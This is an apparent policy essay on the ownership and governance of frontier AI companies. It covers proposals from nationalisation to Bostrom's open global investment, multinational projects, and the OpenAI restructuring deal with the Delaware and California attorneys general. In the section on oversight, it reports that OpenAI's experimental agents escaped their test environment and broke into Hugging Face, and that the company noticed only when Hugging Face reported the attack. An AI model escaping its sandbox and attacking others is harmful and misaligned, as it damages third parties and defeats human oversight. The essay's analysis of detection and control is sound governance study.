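Anyone who favours public control should consider how it would work under the politician they trust least. Ackerman hopes for a left-wing movement willing to take industries from their owners, but a government he liked might control the companies for only four years. A conservative who was glad that Hegseth confronted Anthropic might object if a later secretary of war used the same law against a supplier with conservative views.

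Soft controls are the easiest to reverse. The export restrictions of June 2026 lasted only about three weeks, but a new president could bring them back just as fast. A golden share is more stable, since its vetoes pass to each new administration, including any that the officials who negotiated them would not have trusted. Full nationalisation would give a new president control over the weights, the choice of managers and the model's instructions. Congress could later sell the companies, but it would struggle to delete every copy of the weights that agencies had made.

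A public option would depend on continued government funding. In 2025 Congress took back $1.1 billion it had already approved for public broadcasting. A future Congress could also cut funding for a public model that gave answers it disliked, though people could still use private models. If the public body had published the model's weights, as the Swiss did, anyone could also keep running the old version. Publishing the weights of a frontier model would be much riskier, because nobody can recall them afterward.

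## Should people in other countries own a share?

Nationalised developers, a public model and a sovereign wealth fund would each belong to the people of one country, but frontier AI affects people everywhere. If a call-centre worker in Manila lost her job to an American model, an American fund would pay her nothing, and her government couldn't easily tax the developer's profits.

Most of the reasons for a public share apply to people in other countries as much as to Americans. People all over the world wrote the training data, and a dangerous model could harm any of them. The main exception is public money, since American taxpayers paid for much of the research, though Canada also helped fund Geoffrey Hinton's and Yoshua Bengio's work on neural networks when few others were interested.

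Governments normally put their own citizens first. Few people expect Norway to share its oil fund with Bangladesh, even though burning the oil adds to the floods there. But how governments behave may differ from what they owe people in other countries.

A worldwide payment would be small, but it would matter more to many of the people who got it. Bernie Sanders's fund is supposed to pay out $350 billion a year, or $1,023 for each American. The same money divided among 8.2 billion people comes to about $43 each, which is two weeks' income for someone who lives on $3 a day.

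A national fund could also take money from foreigners. GIC, Singapore's state fund, held Anthropic shares worth about $15 billion at the offer price. If the United States took half the company without paying, GIC would lose about $7.5 billion, and Singaporeans would in effect help pay Americans' dividends.

### A company that anyone can buy into

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), proposes to spread ownership by selling shares worldwide. One or more companies would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), and people, pension funds and governments in any country could invest in them. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Bostrom thinks the industry already roughly fits this model, so his proposal is partly an argument for keeping the present arrangement, and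 especially for not nationalising the companies.

He suggests three classes of shares with the same claim on profits but different voting power. Anyone could buy Class A shares, which would carry one vote each. Only citizens of countries that had agreed to rules for responsible AI could buy Class B shares, with ten votes each. Founders or other key parties would get Class C shares, with 1,000 votes each. A shareholder's portion of the votes could therefore be very different from their portion of the profits.

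| Class | Votes per share | Shares issued | Part of the profits | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9,000 | 90.8% | 32.1% |
| B | 10 | 900 | 9.1% | 32.1% |
| C | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 35.7% |

Bostrom would let even rival powers invest, perhaps up to 20% of the company per country. A country that bought the full 20% in Class A shares would have about 7% of the votes. He says the voting numbers are only illustrations and that votes should ideally be spread widely too, but the basic design doesn't guarantee this.

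The host government could still block an unsafe product, vet staff, or halt work on more advanced models until they met safety standards. It would give up the power to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. Other governments could vote their shares and regulate how people used the models within their own borders. They could also sue a public benefit corporation that neglected its purpose. Under Delaware law, they would need only $2 million of shares in a listed company to do so.

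Bostrom argues that if politicians, pension savers and wealthy families in many countries owned shares in an AI company, self-interest would give them all a reason to oppose a seizure. He expects AI developers to need this protection more than arms manufacturers do, because they may make enormous profits while employing few people and being blamed for lost jobs. A rival state with a large shareholding might also have less reason to race against the company or sabotage it.

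Bostrom wants more owners with a fortune to defend because they will defend it, so the lock-in is deliberate. People who want the public to decide early worry that there will soon be too many such owners. Whether the lock-in is helpful or harmful depends on whether the arrangement those owners defend is a good one.

### The state-run alternatives

Bostrom compares his model with three others, named after the American atomic bomb project, the European physics laboratory CERN and the satellite consortium Intelsat. He asks whether each would share benefits and influence fairly, whether the people who now hold power would accept it, whether it would survive as the money, power and danger involved grew, and whether anyone could set it up in time.

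A Manhattan-style project would belong to the American government, leaving out 95.8% of the world's people. Bostrom measures inequality of ownership with the Gini coefficient, which is higher when ownership is more unequal. If a fraction *p* of humanity owns something in equal parts and everyone else owns none of it, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are 4.2% of humanity, so their figure is 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, so open investment is slightly more equal by this measure.

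Another common measure, the portion held by the largest 1% of owners worldwide, reverses the ranking. The richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth and probably more than half of its shares. If all Americans owned a project equally, the largest 1% of owners would hold only about 24% of it, because Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. Open investment includes more countries but favours the rich within each. The poorer half of humanity would own almost nothing under either arrangement.

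Bostrom's argument about control is stronger. Only a few congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman didn't learn of it until after he became president. Under open investment, a dangerous project would need approval from both the company and the host government, while a state project would need only the government's. The company and the government might still agree on something terrible.

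Several states would jointly own a CERN for AGI. Bostrom concedes that it might be fairer than an American project and more acceptable to other great powers. But unlike CERN, whose physics doesn't need to be kept secret, an AGI laboratory with staff from all over the world would have to protect its weights from spies working for those staff members' governments. It would also need huge public budgets, and private developers could keep competing with it unless states agreed to stop them.

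Intelsat is closer to what Bostrom wants, since its members invested money, earned a return and voted roughly in proportion to their investment and use. The main difference is that he would also let private individuals and companies invest, which would bring in their money and give them an interest in preventing a seizure. He admits that an Intelsat for AGI, as a partnership of governments, might seem more legitimate than a foreign company, and that its members could probably negotiate better tax treatment than foreign shareholders get from the United States.

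Open investment does well on his practical tests largely because most of it already exists. But to protect foreigners, Congress would still have to give up powers it now has, and perhaps bind itself by treaty. That could be nearly as hard as founding a new Intelsat.

### Who can afford it, and who can trust it?

Poor people can't buy shares. Bostrom accepts this, but argues that they would probably have even less influence under the realistic alternatives, an American state project or a private company. Governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for them and let them vote on how to cast the shareholder votes. Taxes on the profits would also pay for services in many countries.

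This would probably give each citizen very little. Suppose a country has 20 million people and a national income of $12 billion. If its government spent 1% of that income on Anthropic shares at the offer price, it would own $120 million of stock, which is about 0.01% of the company and $6 for each citizen. Even if the price rose tenfold, each citizen would have only $60, and the government would have had to take the original money from services such as clinics or schools. Bostrom's best reply is that charities and rich countries could give away a small part of a very large gain. But the poor would then depend on gifts, which owning shares was supposed to avoid.

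Early investors would also keep their advantage. Some of Anthropic's first backers paid about $2 a share, and a Kenyan teacher who bought at the listing paid $83. Her price already included the success investors expected, so she could share only in later gains. Some critics find this especially unfair because they think the founders and early backers made the world more dangerous. A few people had refused to invest for that reason, and open investment would not compensate them for what they gave up.

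Bostrom answered that people who invested under the existing rules should generally be safe from later confiscation, and that anyone who disapproves of them can withhold praise. He said governments could still tax them more, for example by adding ten percentage points to the tax rate on incomes or gains above $1 trillion or 1% of national output. Anthropic's founders each have around $20 billion, so none would pay at those thresholds, but a legislature could choose lower ones. He would rule out only taxes so high that they amounted to seizure, which would presumably include Sanders's 50% levy.

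The most serious objection is that the host state can override foreign owners despite its promises. Critics said that no foreign government could now rely on an American guarantee. Bostrom called this an overstatement, because foreigners still buy American assets and lend to the US government for 30 years at interest rates that are not especially high. He argued that if people trust American property law more than other American promises, that is a reason to build on property law.

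This is convincing for friendly investors such as Singapore, but much less so for the rivals he hopes to calm. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. In 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. Chinese investors would know that they could lose their shares in the crisis the shares were meant to prevent.

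Bostrom suggests stronger protections. A company could keep data centres and copies of its weights abroad, so that a seizure at home wouldn't capture everything. Foreign governments could also hold digital keys to the data centres in the United States. For example, nine countries could each send a coded message at regular intervals, and the machines would run only while at least four messages arrived. No single country could stop the machines, but any six could by withholding their messages. The United States seems very unlikely to agree to this. In 2026 it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk partly because the company might restrict how the military used a model, and this arrangement would let foreign governments switch the model off.

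Owning shares also doesn't guarantee access to the product. When the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, foreign shareholders lost access to the models even though they kept their shares. Bostrom expects rival states to continue their own projects partly for this reason, and he claims only that open investment might make those projects somewhat less urgent.

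### Two projects that governments would own

Some countries may prefer a developer of their own. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, including Bengio, propose a joint project for "bridge powers" in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative. These countries have good researchers and computers, but too few of either to keep up alone. The blueprint warns that countries without a frontier model must either depend on American or Chinese suppliers, who could cut them off, or do without the best AI. The American restrictions seven months later showed that even allies could be cut off.

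The members would contribute money, computers, data or staff, and their contributions could determine how much access they got. The blueprint leaves the voting rules to the founding members. It recommends that appointed managers run the project under the members' supervision, without waiting for unanimous consent. The founding members would also decide who holds the weights. They could license the model to members, run it centrally, publish it or combine these options.

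It is doubtful that other countries could afford a frontier model. According to the blueprint, the United States had nearly 14 times as much AI computing power in October 2025 as the other G7 countries combined. The blueprint estimates that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the computers for it will cost $20.6 billion. The EU's commitments of more than €20 billion could cover a project of about that size. But Anthropic was already spending at a rate of about $70 billion a year in late 2026, although part of that went on serving customers. The blueprint also notes that Anthropic's chief executive expected training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, several times the blueprint's own estimate for that year.

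Abecassis and colleagues hope to make up some of the difference with talent and new methods. They point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes any Canadian or French researcher who has worked in California for 20 years, so it is a better guide to how many people the project could try to recruit than to how many would come. The project would also depend on American chips, at least at first, so the US government would have a way to stop it. A model somewhat behind the frontier could still be useful to hospitals, tax offices and armies that don't want to rely on a foreign supplier.

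In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes bringing America's allies into an American-led project. Members might include Britain, some EU countries, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, along with companies such as Nvidia, Google and OpenAI. His closest precedent is the F-35 fighter. The United States developed it with the American company Lockheed Martin, using money from its allies, and the program ran late and over budget.

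Belfield expects the partnership to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which governments, companies and large investors would share. He considers giving each country one vote, requiring everyone to agree, or weighting votes by contribution, as the International Monetary Fund does. But he thinks the United States would fear deadlock or being outvoted, so it would probably make the decisions itself and consult the others. The computers would be in the United States under American security. Members could use the model over the internet, or licensed organisations in each country could receive copies of its weights.

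| Proposal | Who pays | Who votes | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open investment | Investors anywhere, including governments that choose to buy | Shareholders, according to class; the host government can block products | The company, perhaps with copies abroad |
| Bridge-power project | Member governments, in money or in kind | Founding members would settle the rules | Founding members would decide |
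| Allied partnership | The US and its allies, companies and large investors | The US government decides after consulting the others | A secure American site, perhaps with licensed copies in member countries |

Belfield ranks his partnership against a private and a purely American project on seven qualities. It comes first on five, including legitimacy and safety, second to the American project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his judgments. The legitimacy ranking seems generous for a project in which allies pay but don't vote, although several democratic governments would at least have to debate it in public.

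Allies' influence would come mainly from what they could withhold. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that every manufacturer of advanced chips needs, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. Belfield thinks these countries could use the threat of a rival project to get better terms, but not much better, because several of them rely on American troops for protection.

Countries with no such resources would be left out of both projects. Belfield mentions one possible bargaining chip, the data their people put online. Under the Nagoya Protocol, an international agreement on genetic resources, a country can ask for a share of the benefits when a foreign company develops a drug from one of its plants. Poorer countries could try to negotiate something similar for training data, but they would be starting late, since developers have already copied most public data.

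### What foreigners could buy at Anthropic

Once listed, Anthropic was close to the kind of company Bostrom describes. Foreigners could buy its shares on Nasdaq from 19 November 2026, usually through a broker or a fund, unless sanctions or their own government prevented it. China, for example, restricts how much money its residents can move abroad. According to Forge Global's *anthropic stock*, foreign state investors including MGX, the Qatar Investment Authority and Singapore's Temasek had already invested privately.

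Buyers received Class A shares, and their votes were less diluted than the founders' 50.1% suggests. The founders' Class A shares make up about an eighth of the company and carry about 11% of the general votes. At that rate, a foreign fund with 1% of the company in Class A shares has about 0.9% of the votes. That is close to the 1% it would have under one vote per share, because Amazon, Google and other partners hold so much non-voting stock.

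But those votes can't defeat founders who vote together. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that the weight of the founders' special share adjusts whenever the company issues more stock, so foreigners couldn't outvote them by buying new shares. Bostrom's Class C shares would at least lose weight as the company issued other shares.

The other protections in his model are missing too. The United States hasn't promised not to interfere with Anthropic, and Sanders's bill would treat foreign shareholders the same as American ones. A foreign government that bought 5% of Anthropic would have a financial investment and a voice at shareholder meetings. To stop the company from releasing a dangerous model, it would still have to persuade the founders, the trust or the US government.

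Foreign votes could count for more later. Libnanews reports that the company takes back the special share, without payment, 450 days after too few founders remain to keep it. Class A shareholders of any nationality could then decide general questions. If the founders stay, that may not happen for decades.

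## Who has been deciding, and who has the authority to?

In 1962 Congress wrote the rules on who could own Comsat, the American satellite company, and then let private buyers purchase the shares. Anthropic is also privately owned, but its founders and investors wrote its rules themselves, with no say from elected politicians.

People who want the public to choose who owns frontier AI often also want the public to own it. These are separate claims, and the table gives an example of each combination.

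| | The public gets shares | Private investors keep the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Elected officials decide | Norway's half of new oil licences from 1972 | Comsat |
| The company decides | A gift of shares to citizens on the company's own terms | Anthropic |

A voter could want Congress to decide who owns frontier AI and also hope that it keeps the developers privately owned. Someone who mainly wants a dividend might not care whether it came from a law or a gift. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, an essay on how AI companies could share power, separates four things people mean by democratising AI: wider use, public involvement in development, shared benefits and shared governance. Non-voting shares would provide only shared benefits. The argument that people deserve a say in decisions that could harm them supports letting the public choose the owner, but it doesn't show that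 the public should be the owner, because people also have a say when a legislature they elected keeps the companies privately owned.

### Two attorneys general

So far, the attorneys general of Delaware and California have had more influence over a developer's ownership than any other public officials. Kathy Jennings of Delaware began a review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company that its nonprofit would no longer oversee. She had authority because OpenAI was a Delaware nonprofit, and the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of such nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity", so Jennings was bargaining for the whole world while answering to a state of about a million people. Rob Bonta of California took part because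 his office supervises charities with assets in his state.

In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI accused the group of "serious misconceptions" in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). But under pressure from both attorneys general, it dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's oversight. In late October Jennings and Bonta agreed not to object to a revised plan. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI also signed, details the concessions.

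| What the attorneys general obtained | Its limit |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints and removes the company's directors | This lasts only while it keeps its special Class N shares, which its own board may give up |
| On safety, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not investors' returns | Somebody must first recognise that a decision is about safety |
| The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release | The nonprofit can change the committee's powers if it tells Bonta in advance |
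| At least two of the nonprofit's directors do not sit on the company's board | All the others may sit on both |
| Bonta gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a move out of California | He gets no veto, though he would have time to go to court |

Jennings and Bonta won a lot for the nonprofit, including continued control of the company, which it would have lost under the original plan. But they also let OpenAI remove the cap on investors' returns and leave the nonprofit with about a quarter of the shares. Jennings hired an investment bank, Moelis, to analyse the transaction. Bonta accepted in his memorandum that the terms were fair, relying on what OpenAI had told him. Neither her announcement nor his memorandum shows the calculation.

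Jennings and Bonta's legal task was to protect a charity, so they had no reason to ask whether taxpayers or authors should own part of OpenAI. They could bargain with OpenAI only because its founders had set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. They had no similar power over Anthropic or Google, which were never charities.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes a critic, Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try to use its power once, in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. This episode supports Weissman more than it refutes him, because the board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out.

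A year after the deal, the *OpenAI Report Card*, an unsigned scorecard by critics of the company, found that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. Those nine have to weigh the charity's mission against the company's interests. The second of the two separate directors, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. OpenAI had kept its promise, and the attorneys general could have asked for a majority of separate directors.

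### Could the states be captured?

Both states gain from staying on good terms with OpenAI. The memorandum opens with several paragraphs about OpenAI's jobs and tax payments in California. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists the company's commitment to stay in California alongside the safety concessions Bonta obtained. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. The Daily Journal's *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* (2025) notes that Bonta's approval followed "a heavy lobbying campaign".

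Delaware earns fees and taxes from the many companies that register there. In his office's *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), Delaware senator Chris Coons praised the OpenAI deal partly because it "reinforces Delaware's position at the forefront of corporate governance". In 2026 a state commission drafted a law for companies run by AI, which would protect their owners from some liability. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) quotes state legislator Frank Burns, who saw the draft as a way to bring in more registration money. He also said the state's registration business could die if Congress took over corporate law. That threat gives Delaware some reason not to be too lenient.

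The two attorneys general later acted against OpenAI, which is evidence against capture. After OpenAI's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Jennings's department subpoenaed the company (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). On 16 November Bonta sued both the foundation and the company, asking a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet ruled on his claims.

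Bonta's lawsuit relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which would apply to OpenAI whoever owned it. He probably could have brought the same case without having negotiated over the company's structure, and the structure he negotiated did not prevent the break-in.

### Power on paper

A right to choose directors or halt a release helps only if somebody notices a danger in time. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the system before it is too late. Those people must also be accountable if they fail to act. In frontier AI, different groups hold different parts of this ability. Developers build the models and decide how to use them, outside evaluators can examine models and give warnings but can't stop anything, and governments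 can regulate only within their own borders.

OpenAI's safety committee meets much of this standard. It has a named chair, Zico Kolter, who receives everything the company's directors see and any additional information they get about safety. The committee can also stop a release. But Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a power to stop as real only after someone has used it or tested it under independent observation, and the 2025 agreements don't mention the committee doing either.

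The break-in at Hugging Face shows why detection matters as much as authority. The attack lasted about two and a half days. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped from their test environment. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack. The committee couldn't have stopped an attack nobody had told it about, and neither could directors chosen by Congress.

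Rosenbacke and colleagues would start by having companies record each major decision and publish a summary, which any company can do alone. The summary would include who was responsible, whether anyone had challenged the decision, and what happened afterwards. It would leave out the challengers' names so that junior staff could object without being punished. Rosenbacke's team examined fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to the rules that halt trading on stock exchanges, and found that almost all began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. This is encouraging, but the sample includes only mechanisms people still remember, so it can't show how many similar attempts failed. If the team is right, the public could gain some power to stop a dangerous project long before anyone agreed on who should own the shares.

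### The president

A president can act faster than any state official. In June 2026 the administration restricted Anthropic's newest models within hours and persuaded OpenAI to delay one of its models. Other officials were discussing public shareholdings with the companies at the time. On 29 September Donald Trump and six technology executives signed an accord on "super intelligence". Their companies promised "robust internal controls", but the standards were voluntary, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

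Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, legal scholars who criticise such "presidential regulation", think it compares badly with both laws and ordinary agency rules. When an American agency makes a rule, it normally publishes a draft, invites comments, responds to the important ones and explains its decision. Anyone the rule harms can ask a court to check the explanation. When an official phones a chief executive instead, outsiders may never learn what the official asked for or offered in return, and a later official can change the terms with another call.

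These objections are stronger for shares than for safety. An emergency can justify a quick order, made in private, about a dangerous model, and officials can lift it a few weeks later. Deciding who receives dividends in 2040 is not urgent in the same way. If a developer gave the government 3% of its shares after private talks, voters would struggle to find out whether it had done so in exchange for milder regulation, and a competitor that had refused to give anything would have good reason to suspect that it had.

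The president has a better claim to represent the country than an attorney general elected by one state, and he can draw on intelligence agencies that know what foreign governments are doing. But his authority over ownership is mostly the power to bargain. He can't seize a developer without Congress, and he would probably need its approval even to hold shares that a company donated. He is also vulnerable to capture, because a few executives who want something from him have to persuade only one person. All six companies in the September accord had their chief executive or company president in the room.

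### Congress after the elections

Congress has the broadest authority. It can tax the developers, buy them, regulate them, rewrite the corporate law that governs them or decide openly to leave them alone. Its members vote in public, and its laws bind every company and state.

In November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) reported the day after the election that they and their allies had 54 Senate seats, with two races uncalled. A later count by Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives them 56 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House. The table shows how many Republican votes a bill would need if every Democrat voted for it.

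| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | None |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | Up to 40 |

Wiblin thinks a safety bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, because several Republican senators, including Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, already want Congress to act. A bill on ownership would divide the parties more. Bernie Sanders would have to reintroduce his bill in the new Congress, and it is hard to think of four Republican senators who would vote for it.

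He might not need them. Senate rules allow certain tax and spending bills to pass with a simple majority, a procedure called reconciliation, and his bill is structured as a tax. But the same rules exclude provisions that have only an incidental effect on the budget. The levy might qualify while the commission that votes the public's shares and chooses directors might not, which would make it easier to pass a stake that pays the public than one that also gives it a say in how the companies are run.

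President Trump could still veto legislation. Before the election he said he would become "Mr. Veto" if the Democrats won, then added that "at some point we'll probably make deals", according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). He has spoken warmly of giving the public a stake in AI, so he might well accept a small one. A 50% levy looks out of reach until at least 2029.

Wiblin describes four ways for Congress to make progress on AI despite the veto. It can pass measures that both parties support, attach others to bills the president can hardly refuse, question his nominees, and hold hearings. Wiblin has safety in mind, but the last three could also affect ownership. Congress must pass 12 spending bills each year, and one of them could require any developer that receives federal loans or land for data centres to give shares in return. Senators could ask a nominee for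 commerce secretary what the administration has discussed with the companies about equity. A committee could demand OpenAI's full list of shareholders.

Congress is slow, which favours the present owners, because they keep their shares if 41 senators block every bill. Congress is also short of expertise. Ramzanali and Lenhart want it to create an agency with its own technical and legal staff, because existing officials are applying laws that earlier legislators wrote for other industries. The agency could also advise Congress on ownership, but Congress would first have to agree to create it.

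### Lobbying and campaign money

AI companies and their investors have tried to influence all of these officials. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stricter safety rules.

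Wealthy donors back both sides of the safety debate, so politicians can find an ally whichever view they take. That may keep any single company from capturing the debate on regulation, but it doesn't protect the debate on ownership, because the donors on both sides hold shares in the developers. A candidate who wants the state to take some of those shares can't expect help from either group. The companies could also support a small public stake to head off a larger one, so their approval of a proposal is weak evidence that its terms are good for the public.

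The election results suggest limits to what such spending can achieve. The party more critical of Trump's approach to AI won easily in a year of record political spending by the industry. But Wiblin estimates that AI was perhaps only the fourth or fifth most important cause of the swing, and NPR attributes the result mainly to the cost of living and voters' perception of corruption. The result is therefore not a mandate for or against public ownership of AI.

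### Asking citizens directly

Wiblin cites polls in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He also reports that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. These answers don't show who people think should own the companies, because someone who wants strict tests might trust a private developer with an independent inspector more than a government that inspects itself.

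The results of a poll on ownership would depend heavily on its wording. "Should every American receive a share of the profits from AI?" and "Should the federal government own half of every large AI company?" could both describe Sanders's bill, but the first would surely get more support. For a useful poll, pollsters would state the size of the stake, who would vote the shares, what a household might receive and who would lose money. They would also ask the same people about a tax that raised the same amount, since some supporters of a public stake may simply want AI companies to pay more.

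Organisers use citizens' assemblies to find out what people think after they have studied a question. They choose members by lot so that the group roughly resembles the population, and the members hear from experts, debate and write recommendations. In early 2024, sixty randomly chosen people in Belgium spent three weekends discussing what the European Union should do about AI. A year earlier, in an online exercise with less discussion, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans which principles an AI model should follow, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. Neither exercise was about who should own AI developers.

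The Collective Intelligence Project would go further and give a council of citizens and experts a seat on a developer's board. A council chosen by lot is hard to capture in advance, because nobody knows who its members will be. But whoever organises it chooses the question and the experts. A company that pays for a council can also ignore its advice unless a contract or law requires it to follow that advice.

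Ireland gave a citizens' assembly real influence. From 2016 to 2018, 99 citizens under an independent chair considered abortion and other subjects. They recommended changing the constitution's ban on abortion, parliament drafted the change, and about two-thirds of voters approved it in a referendum. The United States has no national referendum, so Congress would have to take the final vote on AI ownership. An assembly could still compare a tax, a non-voting stake and the status quo before legislators committed to one, and it would cost very little compared with any of them.

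### What remains with the firms

When none of these bodies acts, the decision belongs to directors and shareholders. Anthropic's plan to put 5% of its shares in a public benefit fund needed approval from its stockholders, and seven founders hold most of the votes. Only the developers' investors agreed to these arrangements, and they did so when they bought their shares.

The firms know more than any legislator about their models and finances, so they are best placed to judge how an arrangement would affect their work, but not what would be fair to everyone else. Capture in the usual sense, where an industry gains influence over the officials who oversee it, doesn't apply to the firms because they are the industry.

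Giving employees more votes would give a say to some people who know the technology and may object to a dangerous decision. The Collective Intelligence Project points to Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company whose employees received shares with ten votes each when it listed in 2021. It also warns that staff may not always act for the public when they stand to make a great deal of money. OpenAI's employees overruled the board in 2023 without special shares. Many of them had a financial interest in Altman's return, because a planned sale of employees' shares depended on the company's survival.

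Control of OpenAI could still change without a vote by any legislature. The foundation's board may give up its Class N shares, and with them its right to choose the company's directors. It would have to tell California's attorney general 21 days beforehand.
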